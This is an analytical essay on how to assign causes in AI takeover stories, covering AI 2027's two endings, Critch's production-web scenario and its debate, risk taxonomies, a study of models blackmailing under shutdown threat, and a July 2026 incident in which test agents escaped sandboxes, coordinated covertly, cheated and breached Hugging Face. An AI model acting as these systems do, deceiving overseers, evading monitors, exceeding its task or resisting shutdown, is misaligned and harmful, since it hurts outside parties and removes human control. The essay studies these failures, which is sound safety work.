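In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 as planned. Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and the armed forces. It then agrees on a joint successor with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. In 2030, that successor kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

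In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a weaker system that reasons in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its reasoning, so it can't plot unnoticed. The researchers learn enough from it to train an aligned successor. By April 2028 they have an aligned superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. DeepCent's misaligned system is weaker and settles for a share of the resources in space.

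| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenBrain's system at the vote** | Agent-4, misaligned | Agent-4, misaligned |
| **DeepCent's position at the vote** | two months behind | two months behind |
| **Evidence of misalignment** | worrying but inconclusive | worrying but inconclusive |
| **The vote** | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down |
| **OpenBrain's superintelligence** | December 2027, misaligned | April 2028, aligned |
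| **Outcome** | almost everyone dies | humans keep control |

### What made the difference

The race ending happened rather than the slowdown ending because the committee voted to continue. Misalignment and the close rival fail Lipton's condition because both are also present in the slowdown ending. The vote also passes Schaffer's test, since AI 2027 describes what would have followed if it had gone the other way. Misalignment and competitive pressure are still causes of the deaths, but in this comparison they are background conditions, like the oxygen in the forest fire.

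Two members would have to change sides to reverse a 6–4 vote. One change would produce a tie, and "AI 2027" doesn't say what would happen then. So the committee's decision can be a cause of the takeover even if no single member's vote passes the test.

Comparing the endings also does not explain why the vote goes one way rather than the other. AI 2027 attributes the vote in the slowdown ending to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. But in the race ending, the public is just as angry and the members have seen the same memo.

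Misalignment becomes the answer only if we compare the race ending with a third history, in which Agent-4 was aligned from the start. OpenBrain could then have raced on and built an aligned successor. DeepCent's system might still have been misaligned, but OpenBrain would have been at least as well placed to deal with it as in the slowdown ending. In a 2025 note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that most leading AI companies are arguably aiming for something like the race ending, but with AIs that were never misaligned. They had spoken privately to people at these companies, and most did not seem to think they would need to slow down. Some of the companies have since called for a slower pace. After a takeover, someone who had hoped for that future would ask why the alignment had failed and might never ask about the vote.

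Competitive pressure becomes the answer if the rival in the third history is years behind. The committee would then have lost one of its main reasons to continue, and *AI 2027* does say that China's closeness pushes the United States to press on despite the warning signs. But another episode in the race ending suggests that a longer lead might not have been enough to bring about a slowdown. A month after the vote, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. The lead, which at the vote was too small to give up, is now itself the reason to continue. The decision-makers also stand to lose power if they slow down. With a rival years behind, they could have slowed down without losing the lead, but they might not have chosen to.

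A gap of years would also require more than one change to the story. DeepCent was only about six months behind in mid-2026, before the theft, so better security at OpenBrain would not have been enough. A change that large might also have affected Agent-4 itself. AI 2027 says that attempts to align Agent-4 failed partly because decision-makers were unwilling to give up performance for safety. If a company with a lead of years would have been more willing to do so, then competitive pressure helped to cause the misalignment, as in the version of the race model where a hurried developer cuts its safety work.

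### What the authors wanted from a second ending

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they do not endorse the slowdown ending as a plan, and they say it makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. That ending also leaves a small committee in control of a superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, though Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. The vote may therefore not explain why there was a takeover rather than a world where power stayed widely shared.

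Lifland gave several reasons for the second ending in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The authors wanted to work out what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident of disaster than they were. For a while they tried to write a slowdown that would still end well if alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but they could not make one seem realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe.

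The vote to continue caused a takeover rather than survival only if humans would have survived after a vote to slow down. They do survive in the slowdown ending, but Lifland agreed with his interviewer that in several places humanity gets luckier than it should. OpenBrain has little time to check whether its improvements work, and they happen to. A more careful claim is that the vote to continue raised the risk of takeover. The size of that increase depends on how likely a few months of work were to succeed, and Lifland says the authors put different probabilities on the slowdown going well.

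### If slowing down only changes the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would put that probability close to zero. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Developers train these systems to behave well but can't choose what the systems end up wanting, so a superintelligence would probably have aims that nobody intended. It would then have little reason to leave humans the resources they need to live. Methods that had worked on weaker systems would have only one chance to work on a system that could overpower its makers.

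If they are right, the supposedly aligned superintelligence of April 2028 would have been misaligned, and humans would have lost control a few months later than in the race ending. The vote would still have caused a superintelligence to arrive in December rather than April. It would not have caused a takeover rather than survival, because a takeover would have happened either way. The race model gives the same result when further testing finds nothing wrong.

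The argument applies to a short slowdown by one company, but the committee's government could in principle have sought a stronger measure. The table shows the likely outcome of three alternatives to continuing, both if alignment is achievable in a few months and if it is beyond present methods.

| Instead of continuing | Alignment takes a few months | Present methods cannot achieve it |
|---|---|---|
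| **OpenBrain slows down briefly** | humans keep control | takeover, some months later |
| **OpenBrain stops and DeepCent goes on** | probably a takeover by DeepCent's system | takeover by DeepCent's system |
| **Both countries stop** | humans keep control while the halt lasts | humans keep control while the halt lasts |

The middle row includes "probably" because in the slowdown ending China, afraid of falling behind, settles for a quick alignment strategy that fails. Only in the bottom row do humans keep control under either assumption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a halt until developers can build a superintelligence safely. It accepts that the United States would give up its lead, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. Someone who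 agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the cause of extinction rather than survival is that somebody built a superintelligence when nobody should have, and would treat the committee's choice between two speeds as a detail.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is weakened by the fact that slowing down, in the story, involves more than waiting. It also means replacing Agent-4 with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, whereas Agent-4 could make it 70 times faster. This change of design could succeed where a delay alone would not, but its benefit fades as the systems improve. By Safer-3 the reasoning is no longer fully transparent to people, and AIs write most of the case that Safer-4 is safe. The alignment team knows that it has only one chance to get Safer-4 right. This is the least convincing part of the slowdown ending, and Yudkowsky and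 Soares are right to criticize it. Their criticism doesn't show that every present method must fail, however, so it remains uncertain whether the vote was a cause of takeover rather than survival.

### Other places for the fork

Readers of *AI 2027* come away thinking about the vote partly because *AI 2027* puts the fork there. The placement of the fork determines which contrast readers see, because everything before it is the same in both endings and so can't explain why they differ. The fork could have come earlier in 2027, with China's theft of OpenBrain's model succeeding in one branch and failing in the other. If the endings had still differed, readers would have blamed poor security. The fork could also have been over whether anyone noticed Agent-4's sabotage. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody would have, and in that case there might have been no vote.

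The authors had a good reason to put the fork at a decision, since they wanted to show which choices matter. But this favours human decisions over technical facts, such as whether Agent-4 is aligned, which nobody in the story can settle by a vote. The authors explored many other branches while writing and invited readers to write their own. They have since changed some of their assumptions. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only a month behind it. The new story also questions whether OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down, and a reader's comment on it says the changed assumption concerns "Agent-4's resistance". If Agent-4 could resist successfully, the vote to slow down might have come too late.

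The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan, *AI 2040*, emphasizes the race to superintelligence. The plan is explicitly a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly instead of racing in secret. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that racing to superintelligence creates five huge problems, including AIs that nobody can control. He treats misalignment, or at least the failure to contain it, as partly an effect of competition.

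*AI 2027* already warned that an international race would lead developers to cut corners on safety. It compared two votes by a committee that was already in a race, while the new scenario compares the race with an agreement not to have it. This change in the alternative need not reflect a new view of what would cause a takeover.

Kokotajlo also says in the interview that alignment is probably solvable with enough time. That view falls between the optimism of the slowdown ending and the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, but it doesn't specify how much time is enough. Some readers commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* doubted that the delay in that scenario would be long enough. One argued that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on large data centres wouldn't cover. Others preferred the scenario's "Plan S", which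 aims to buy more than 25 years, and a reply on the authors' behalf conceded that it "might even be better than Plan A".

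## An economy of competing automated companies: competition or misalignment as the failure

In *AI 2027*, one company has the most dangerous system and a committee votes on whether to keep using it. In other takeover stories, nobody has such a vote. The AI researcher Andrew Critch published several of these in March 2021 in an online forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that many actors are powerful rather than one. Critch attributed these disasters to competition, but several researchers replied in the comments that the AI systems were simply misaligned.

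### The production web

Critch's best-known story begins when researchers publish a new algorithm and rival technology companies turn it into "management assistants". The software analyses a company's finances and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can direct their staff for them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, and the software soon replaces managers, including some chief executives, in nearly every industry.

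The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than the rest, so they trade more and more with one another. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robotic factories that can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

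Everyone else gets a flood of cheap goods. Because human-run banks are too slow for the companies, they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Low prices also make it hard to show in court that the companies harm consumers. Even their board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much for basic needs to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy what people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

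This story is an AI takeover because humans lose control and cannot take it back, even though no system seizes power on a particular day.

### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Critch then retells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Another version takes months rather than years.

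Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when something disturbs one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people can take the lead. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay behind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, wrote in a comment that roles and market structure (for example, whether there are monopolies or unions, and how regulation works) explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

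In contrastive terms, no single company's automation made the difference between extinction and survival, because other companies would have automated anyway. The production web has many such backups across the economy, while the race model had only one, a rival a month behind. Particular companies can still explain other contrasts, such as why management was automated before engineering rather than after.

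Critch describes the cause of the disaster in two ways. In the first, many agents together destroyed humanity, and none was primarily responsible. In the second, competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded humans. He thinks the two descriptions are compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and the second suggests reducing the pressure and making dealings between companies more cooperative. He calls both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary", so he does not blame competition alone.

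Critch makes a similar point about war. Suppose two countries each build an AI system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The malfunction explains why the war began that day rather than another, but it led to annihilation rather than a repair because the countries had a policy of meeting threats with threats. He concludes that the same event can be both an accident and the product of a harmful process.

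### The reply from alignment researchers

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment theory, commented that these disasters seemed to happen because the systems were misaligned in the usual sense, with each failing to pursue the goals of its own user or owner.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took the same view and looked for the point in the story at which an aligned company would behave like the ones Critch describes. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Christiano argued that competition can force companies to produce a great deal without determining what happens to the output. He asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders would disappear if all the machines shared it.

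Christiano would expect an aligned automated chief executive to talk openly with board members when they become unsure whether their company is serving them. It would want their help, because the outcome ahead is catastrophic by its own standards too. When food and oxygen run short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for factories. Carl Shulman, who also writes about risks from AI, extended the argument to governments. Aligned advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated AI was about to kill them along with everyone else. A handful of powers could force a slowdown, and they would be few enough to strike a bargain.

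Critch answered that by this stage the board would already have told its system to consult it less often. At first, regular check-ins between the board and the automated chief executive keep the system's decisions close to what the board wants. Then the board notices that the check-ins slow the company down. The system might warn that dropping them will make its decisions worse by the board's own standards, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the owners ignore the warnings they get because they have failed to bargain with one another.

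Christiano called such a system "a paradigm example of being misaligned", because it keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want. He granted that an aligned system might still fail at bargaining, but he did not accept that permission to move fast would lead it to do things it knew would kill its owners.

Part of this exchange was about the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it unsafe to round a number very close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. But this implies disaster only if all million decisions have to go well, and an economy can absorb many bad decisions. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees, and held that the story is risky exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned. Critch agreed to call the companies misaligned, though he preferred "imperfectly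 aligned". He thinks the web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, while each part is aligned well enough that the people who deal with it let it keep running.

Christiano is right that the story, as Critch wrote it, involves misalignment. Critch says that the companies' true objectives are opaque and come from training that favoured productive business practices, which is different from serving shareholders. By the end, the systems are following strategies that their developers would certainly reject. However, this misalignment does not rule out competition as another cause of the extinction.

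### The dispute with its contrasts stated

Critch and Christiano both want to know why humanity dies out rather than survives. They therefore share an effect contrast, unlike the two investigators of the hurried release, but they differ over the cause contrast.

| | Christiano's comparison | Critch's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **What stays the same** | competition between companies | the AI systems |
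| **What changes** | the systems serve their owners better | the companies coordinate to limit competition |
| **What would follow** | the systems warn their owners and protect what they need | boards can afford to keep checking their systems |
| **Cause of extinction rather than survival** | poorly aligned rather than well-aligned systems | unrestrained competition rather than coordination |

If humans would survive in both comparisons, both causal claims pass Schaffer's test, just as pressure and misalignment both passed against "no catastrophe" in the race model. There is then no dispute left over which failure was "the" cause. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for his *Alignment Newsletter*, came close to saying that both claims pass. He found Critch's story quite similar to one that Christiano published a week later, although Critch's was framed more as a failure of coordination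 and Christiano's as a failure of alignment. Shah thought that removing or greatly reducing either failure would make both stories implausible, and Critch agreed.

A factual disagreement remains about what well-aligned systems would do under the same competition. Christiano thinks that they would hold their own, because looking after humans costs very little. Take someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.)

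Critch replied that small advantages add up without becoming large enough to alarm a regulator. He added that people who want influence would find it easiest to copy, or invest in, organisations that pursue only influence. Christiano asked why those organisations would be better at gaining it. An American manufacturer that freely shared its know-how with Chinese manufacturers would do worse than one that charged for it, so competition would not favour sharing. Critch suggested that highly automated companies could negotiate deals that benefited both sides. This is the weakest part of his case, because systems aligned with their owners could presumably negotiate the same deals.

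He has a stronger case when he doubts that the systems would stay aligned. Competition pushes boards to drop the check-ins, and dropping them makes the systems less aligned. Pressure and misalignment are then part of the same causal chain, as they were when the hurried developer cut its safety work. "The same competition with better-aligned systems" is still a legitimate contrast, but competition tends to undo the alignment that this contrast assumes.

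One commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, a company under less pressure could keep its systems aligned for a long time. But check-ins might become harder as systems improve, until each one takes a large fraction of the effort of training the system. Limiting competition would then probably only delay the disaster, and preventing it would require better alignment methods.

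Shulman's position shows how far the two sides can agree. He doubted that companies could end up destroying everyone without an extreme failure of alignment. But he also named competitive pressure as the main reason anyone would release poorly aligned systems, with enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, rather than hold them back.

Another commenter described a war in which the AI systems are mostly aligned but bad at military strategy. The systems sincerely advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats, and the governments trust them because they have done well at other tasks. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast such a disaster. If he is wrong, incompetence could cause a catastrophe that better alignment would not have prevented.

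The researchers also disagreed about what to work on. Critch thought a newcomer would do more good by studying cooperation, because companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story are trying to do that and failing. Agreeing on the causes would not settle where extra effort would help most. Shah guessed the choice mattered less than which topic a given researcher found more interesting, and Critch emphatically agreed.

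### Sorting risks by their causes

A list of risks can involve the same choice between causes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the sources of catastrophe into four categories and assigns a kind of cause to each.

| Category | Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | intentional | terrorists use AI to design a pathogen |
| **AI race** | environmental or structural | companies put profits before safety |
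| **Organizational risks** | accidental | a developer suppresses internal concerns |
| **Rogue AIs** | internal | a system deceives its overseers and seeks power |

A developer that releases a misaligned system because its rivals are close behind belongs under both "AI race" and "rogue AIs". If it also ignored its own safety staff, it belongs under "organizational risks" too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the four categories as sources of risk that warrant intervention, and the overlap is harmless for that purpose. They suggest safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI to counter a race, and technical research to counter rogue AIs, either of which could prevent the same takeover.

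Because the categories overlap, adding the probability of catastrophe from a race to the probability of catastrophe from rogue AI would count some takeovers twice. Putting each takeover in a single category avoids this, but requires deciding which cause matters most. Critch's post quotes a case from AI Impacts, a research group, in which a businessman called Bob knowingly lets AI systems take control of the future in exchange for a thriving business. This case is hard to sort because the disaster needed both Bob's misuse of the AI and the AI's misalignment.

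*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions instead of attributing it to one source. It classifies the gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, and lets the responsible entity vary. This avoids having to choose between humans and AI systems as the cause.

### Gradual disempowerment

The classification's example of gradual loss of control is close to the production web. In that example, widely used AI displaces people from their jobs until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry to other systems on which society depends. It argues that humans could permanently lose influence over these systems as AI improves step by step. No one breakthrough or openly hostile AI would be needed, because existing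 trends and incentives could be enough.

Christiano's question of whether systems that served their owners would let this happen also applies to gradual disempowerment. In the production web, such systems would have a strong reason to prevent the outcome, because shareholders die along with everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, the harm might be spread less evenly. Systems might serve shareholders faithfully while people who own no shares lose their wages and political influence. Christiano had noted in the thread that the existing economy serves some people much better than others, but he treated this as separate from Critch's claim that companies would fail their own shareholders. For gradual disempowerment, this inequality is the central problem. A contrast with "better-aligned systems" therefore needs to specify whose wishes the systems would follow, since alignment with owners might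 prevent the production web and still leave most people powerless.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that humans could lose control even without a hostile AI system, so an inquiry that looked only for one could miss what had happened. They say that the future may depend both on preventing hostile goals in AI and on ensuring that human values guide how society evolves. Their view is compatible with misalignment being a cause of many takeovers.

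*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If mass unemployment or political conflict halted AI development partway, the same incentives would lead to a crisis from which humans might recover. The incentives would then explain why there was a crisis rather than stability, but not why the loss of control became permanent.

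### Alignment failure as "structural"

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) start from simulations in which language models resorted to blackmail when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. They argue that a model trained on human writing learns the whole range of ways people deal with one another, including coercion, and reproduces coercion in situations where people have often used it. On this account, the blackmail is not the malfunction people tend to see it as. This use of "structural" differs from the more common one, which usually directs attention to incentives and institutions, as when Hendrycks and colleagues apply the word to races.

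They base this on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that human relationships take four basic forms: communal sharing, hierarchy, balanced exchange and market pricing. Blackmail combines hierarchy with market pricing, because one side has the power to impose terms and names a price for its silence. On this view, blackmail differs only in degree from an ultimatum in an ordinary negotiation. A direct test would compare similar models trained on different records of human behaviour, to see whether those trained on less material about coercion used it less.

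The structure in this argument is what a model has learned, which Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call an internal cause. A developer with no rivals would face the same problem if it trained its model on the same text. The argument therefore offers an explanation of why models sometimes coerce people rather than always cooperating, but it leaves open whether competition caused the release of any particular model. By Lipton's condition, it also could not explain why one developer's system took power and another's did not if both had learned from much the same writing.

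Sornette and colleagues do not take "structural" to mean unavoidable either. They call constraints essential for reducing risk in many situations, though they think it largely illusory to hope that constraints could eliminate coercive behaviour completely. They also expect restraint to become less reliable as systems act faster, on a larger scale and with more at stake, and want governance to address incentives and the conditions of deployment as well as the models. In Critch's story, the boards ask for speed when they give up their check-ins. If Sornette and colleagues are right, competition could make a model more dangerous without changing what it has learned.

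## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The catastrophes discussed so far are imaginary, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People cut the agents off and shut them down, so the incident was not a takeover. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The incident is useful here because real parties, some with a lot to lose, have named different causes for it.

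### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

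On 8 July, some agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. They also found flaws in that service that let them reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. They also counted about 700 agents that went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

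According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. They took passwords and keys, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruders were its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about something else. It said so publicly a day later.

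### From a security failure to misalignment

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI called the event a "security incident". It said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had got out of the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It promised better containment, monitoring and access controls, and mentioned alignment only as one of several things to strengthen. The implied comparison is with a test in which the same determined agents stayed inside the sandbox. Security engineers usually make this kind of comparison, because they expect attacks and ask why the defences failed.

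OpenAI later said it had used its ordinary procedure for security incidents. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it added that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question".

By 26 August the emphasis had changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* summarized the new position, that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. This explanation contrasts OpenAI's agents with agents that would have stopped or asked for help in the same insecure sandbox.

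The two explanations are compatible, for the same reason that pressure and misalignment were in the race model. Either a sealed sandbox or better-behaved agents would have prevented the escape. But the security explanation depends on which change to the sandbox one imagines. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the software service, and it blocked the flaws they had used. Within days, other agents got out through a different flaw. The particular flaw therefore made little difference, because the agents could use another. Removing the sandbox's connection to the service might have made a large difference. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes press reports in which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that this connection meant the environment was never truly sealed.

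OpenAI traces part of the misalignment to training. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the main model found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings like this as training went on. That makes it plausible that the rewards caused the behaviour in July, but a rise during training does not show how a model trained differently would have behaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has suggested testing this, including by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

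Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, rejected the talk of misalignment and said the model "was doing what it was asked". Alan Woodward, another security expert, agreed. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a forum post, quotes both men but disagrees with them. On the experts' view, the instructions were at fault, so the break-in should be compared with what the same model would have done with better instructions.

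In a later experiment, OpenAI gave the model the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT customers, and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. Disputes about causes rarely include an experiment that changes the supposed cause. However, OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the instructions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the agents were given.

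The agents' recorded reasoning counts against the view that they merely did as they were told. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." Clearer instructions might have stopped it, but it already recognized that the attack was arguably outside the limits of its task. A strategy that developers would reject is misaligned even if a firmer instruction would have prevented it.

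### Tasks with no safe way to stop

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI describes the problem as "difficult tasks without a safe exit".

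This description combines two possible changes. Someone could have removed the impossible tasks, or OpenAI could have trained its models to report that a task was broken and stop. Removing the tasks would have involved the people who built ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues note that the builders had not meant to include impossible tasks and could not always tell which ones were impossible. Training the models to stop was OpenAI's job alone. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for recognizing broken tasks.

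Under Lipton's difference condition, an impossible task cannot explain why one stuck agent joined the attack and another did not. Some agents read the board and left. One of them reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking," and declined to take part. The difference was probably due to something that varied between runs of the same model, such as which messages an agent happened to read. One agent had paused over whether to attack Hugging Face when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent then went ahead.

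We can also ask why the agents attacked Hugging Face instead of submitting their own answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could generate the answer to any task. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they had. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

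The agents' mistake about the scorer therefore helps explain why they attacked Hugging Face rather than handing in a dishonest answer, but not why they cheated at all. If they had known how OpenAI scored the test, they might not have attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have recorded high scores from models that were just as willing to cheat.

### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert from a security tool traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs,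 and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Stopping the run on 27 June might have protected Hugging Face, depending on how long staff stopped it for. OpenAI interrupted its tests in July, and the attack began days after they resumed, so a two-day halt in June might have achieved just as little. A halt that lasted until somebody understood what the message board was for could well have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the board's significance in early July.

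Stopping in May might have done more than stopping in June, because it could have changed the model as well as the test. OpenAI reports that it trained the main model while agents had the unintended message board and internet access. The missed warning may therefore have contributed to the misalignment, just as pressure did when the hurried developer cut its safety work.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it did not run this software on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the lack of this monitoring helps explain why the breach came as a surprise. It also helps explain why the breach happened, but only if the team would have acted on the alert, and on 27 June an alert had not been enough. For the most severe alerts,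 OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) focus on these decisions in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, published in Tech Policy Press on 3 November. They argue that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" make the incident sound like the act of an independent machine and hide what managers chose to do. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held to account. They count 64 days from the first observation in May to the shutdown of the last copy of the model on 29 July. They warn that an inquiry that starts from the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence.

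Nguyen and colleagues' timeline makes a good case that people could have acted differently with the same models. But it links the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June, whereas Wijk and colleagues counted them between 8 and 13 July, on a new board, so these figures don't measure what the staff disregarded in June. Nguyen and colleagues also go too far in treating misalignment and human decisions as competing explanations. OpenAI chose how to train the model, so an explanation that begins with the model's behaviour can lead back to the company, and it hides management's decisions only if the inquiry stops at that behaviour.

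### The accounts side by side

Almost none of these parties state their contrast explicitly, so the comparisons in the table are inferred mostly from what each party says should have been different.

| Account | Why this, rather than what? | Cause selected | Party it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 21 July** | agents got out rather than staying in the sandbox | software flaws and weak containment | OpenAI's security staff and a software supplier |
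| **OpenAI, 26 August, on alignment** | agents broke the rules rather than stopping or asking | misalignment, partly rewarded in training | the models and those who trained them |
| **OpenAI, 26 August, on monitoring** | the breach went unnoticed rather than setting off an early alert | monitoring left off | those who set up the tests |
| **OpenAI, 26 August, on the tasks** | agents cheated rather than giving up | impossible tasks and no reward for stopping | ExploitGym's makers and OpenAI's trainers |
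| **Axios, 26 August, on the June alert** | the tests continued rather than stopping in time | the decision to let the run go on | OpenAI's incident responders |
| **Stamos and Woodward, July** | the model attacked outsiders rather than keeping to a narrower task | poor instructions | whoever wrote the instructions |
| **Nguyen and colleagues, 3 November** | OpenAI carried on for weeks rather than stopping at a warning | management's decisions | OpenAI's managers |

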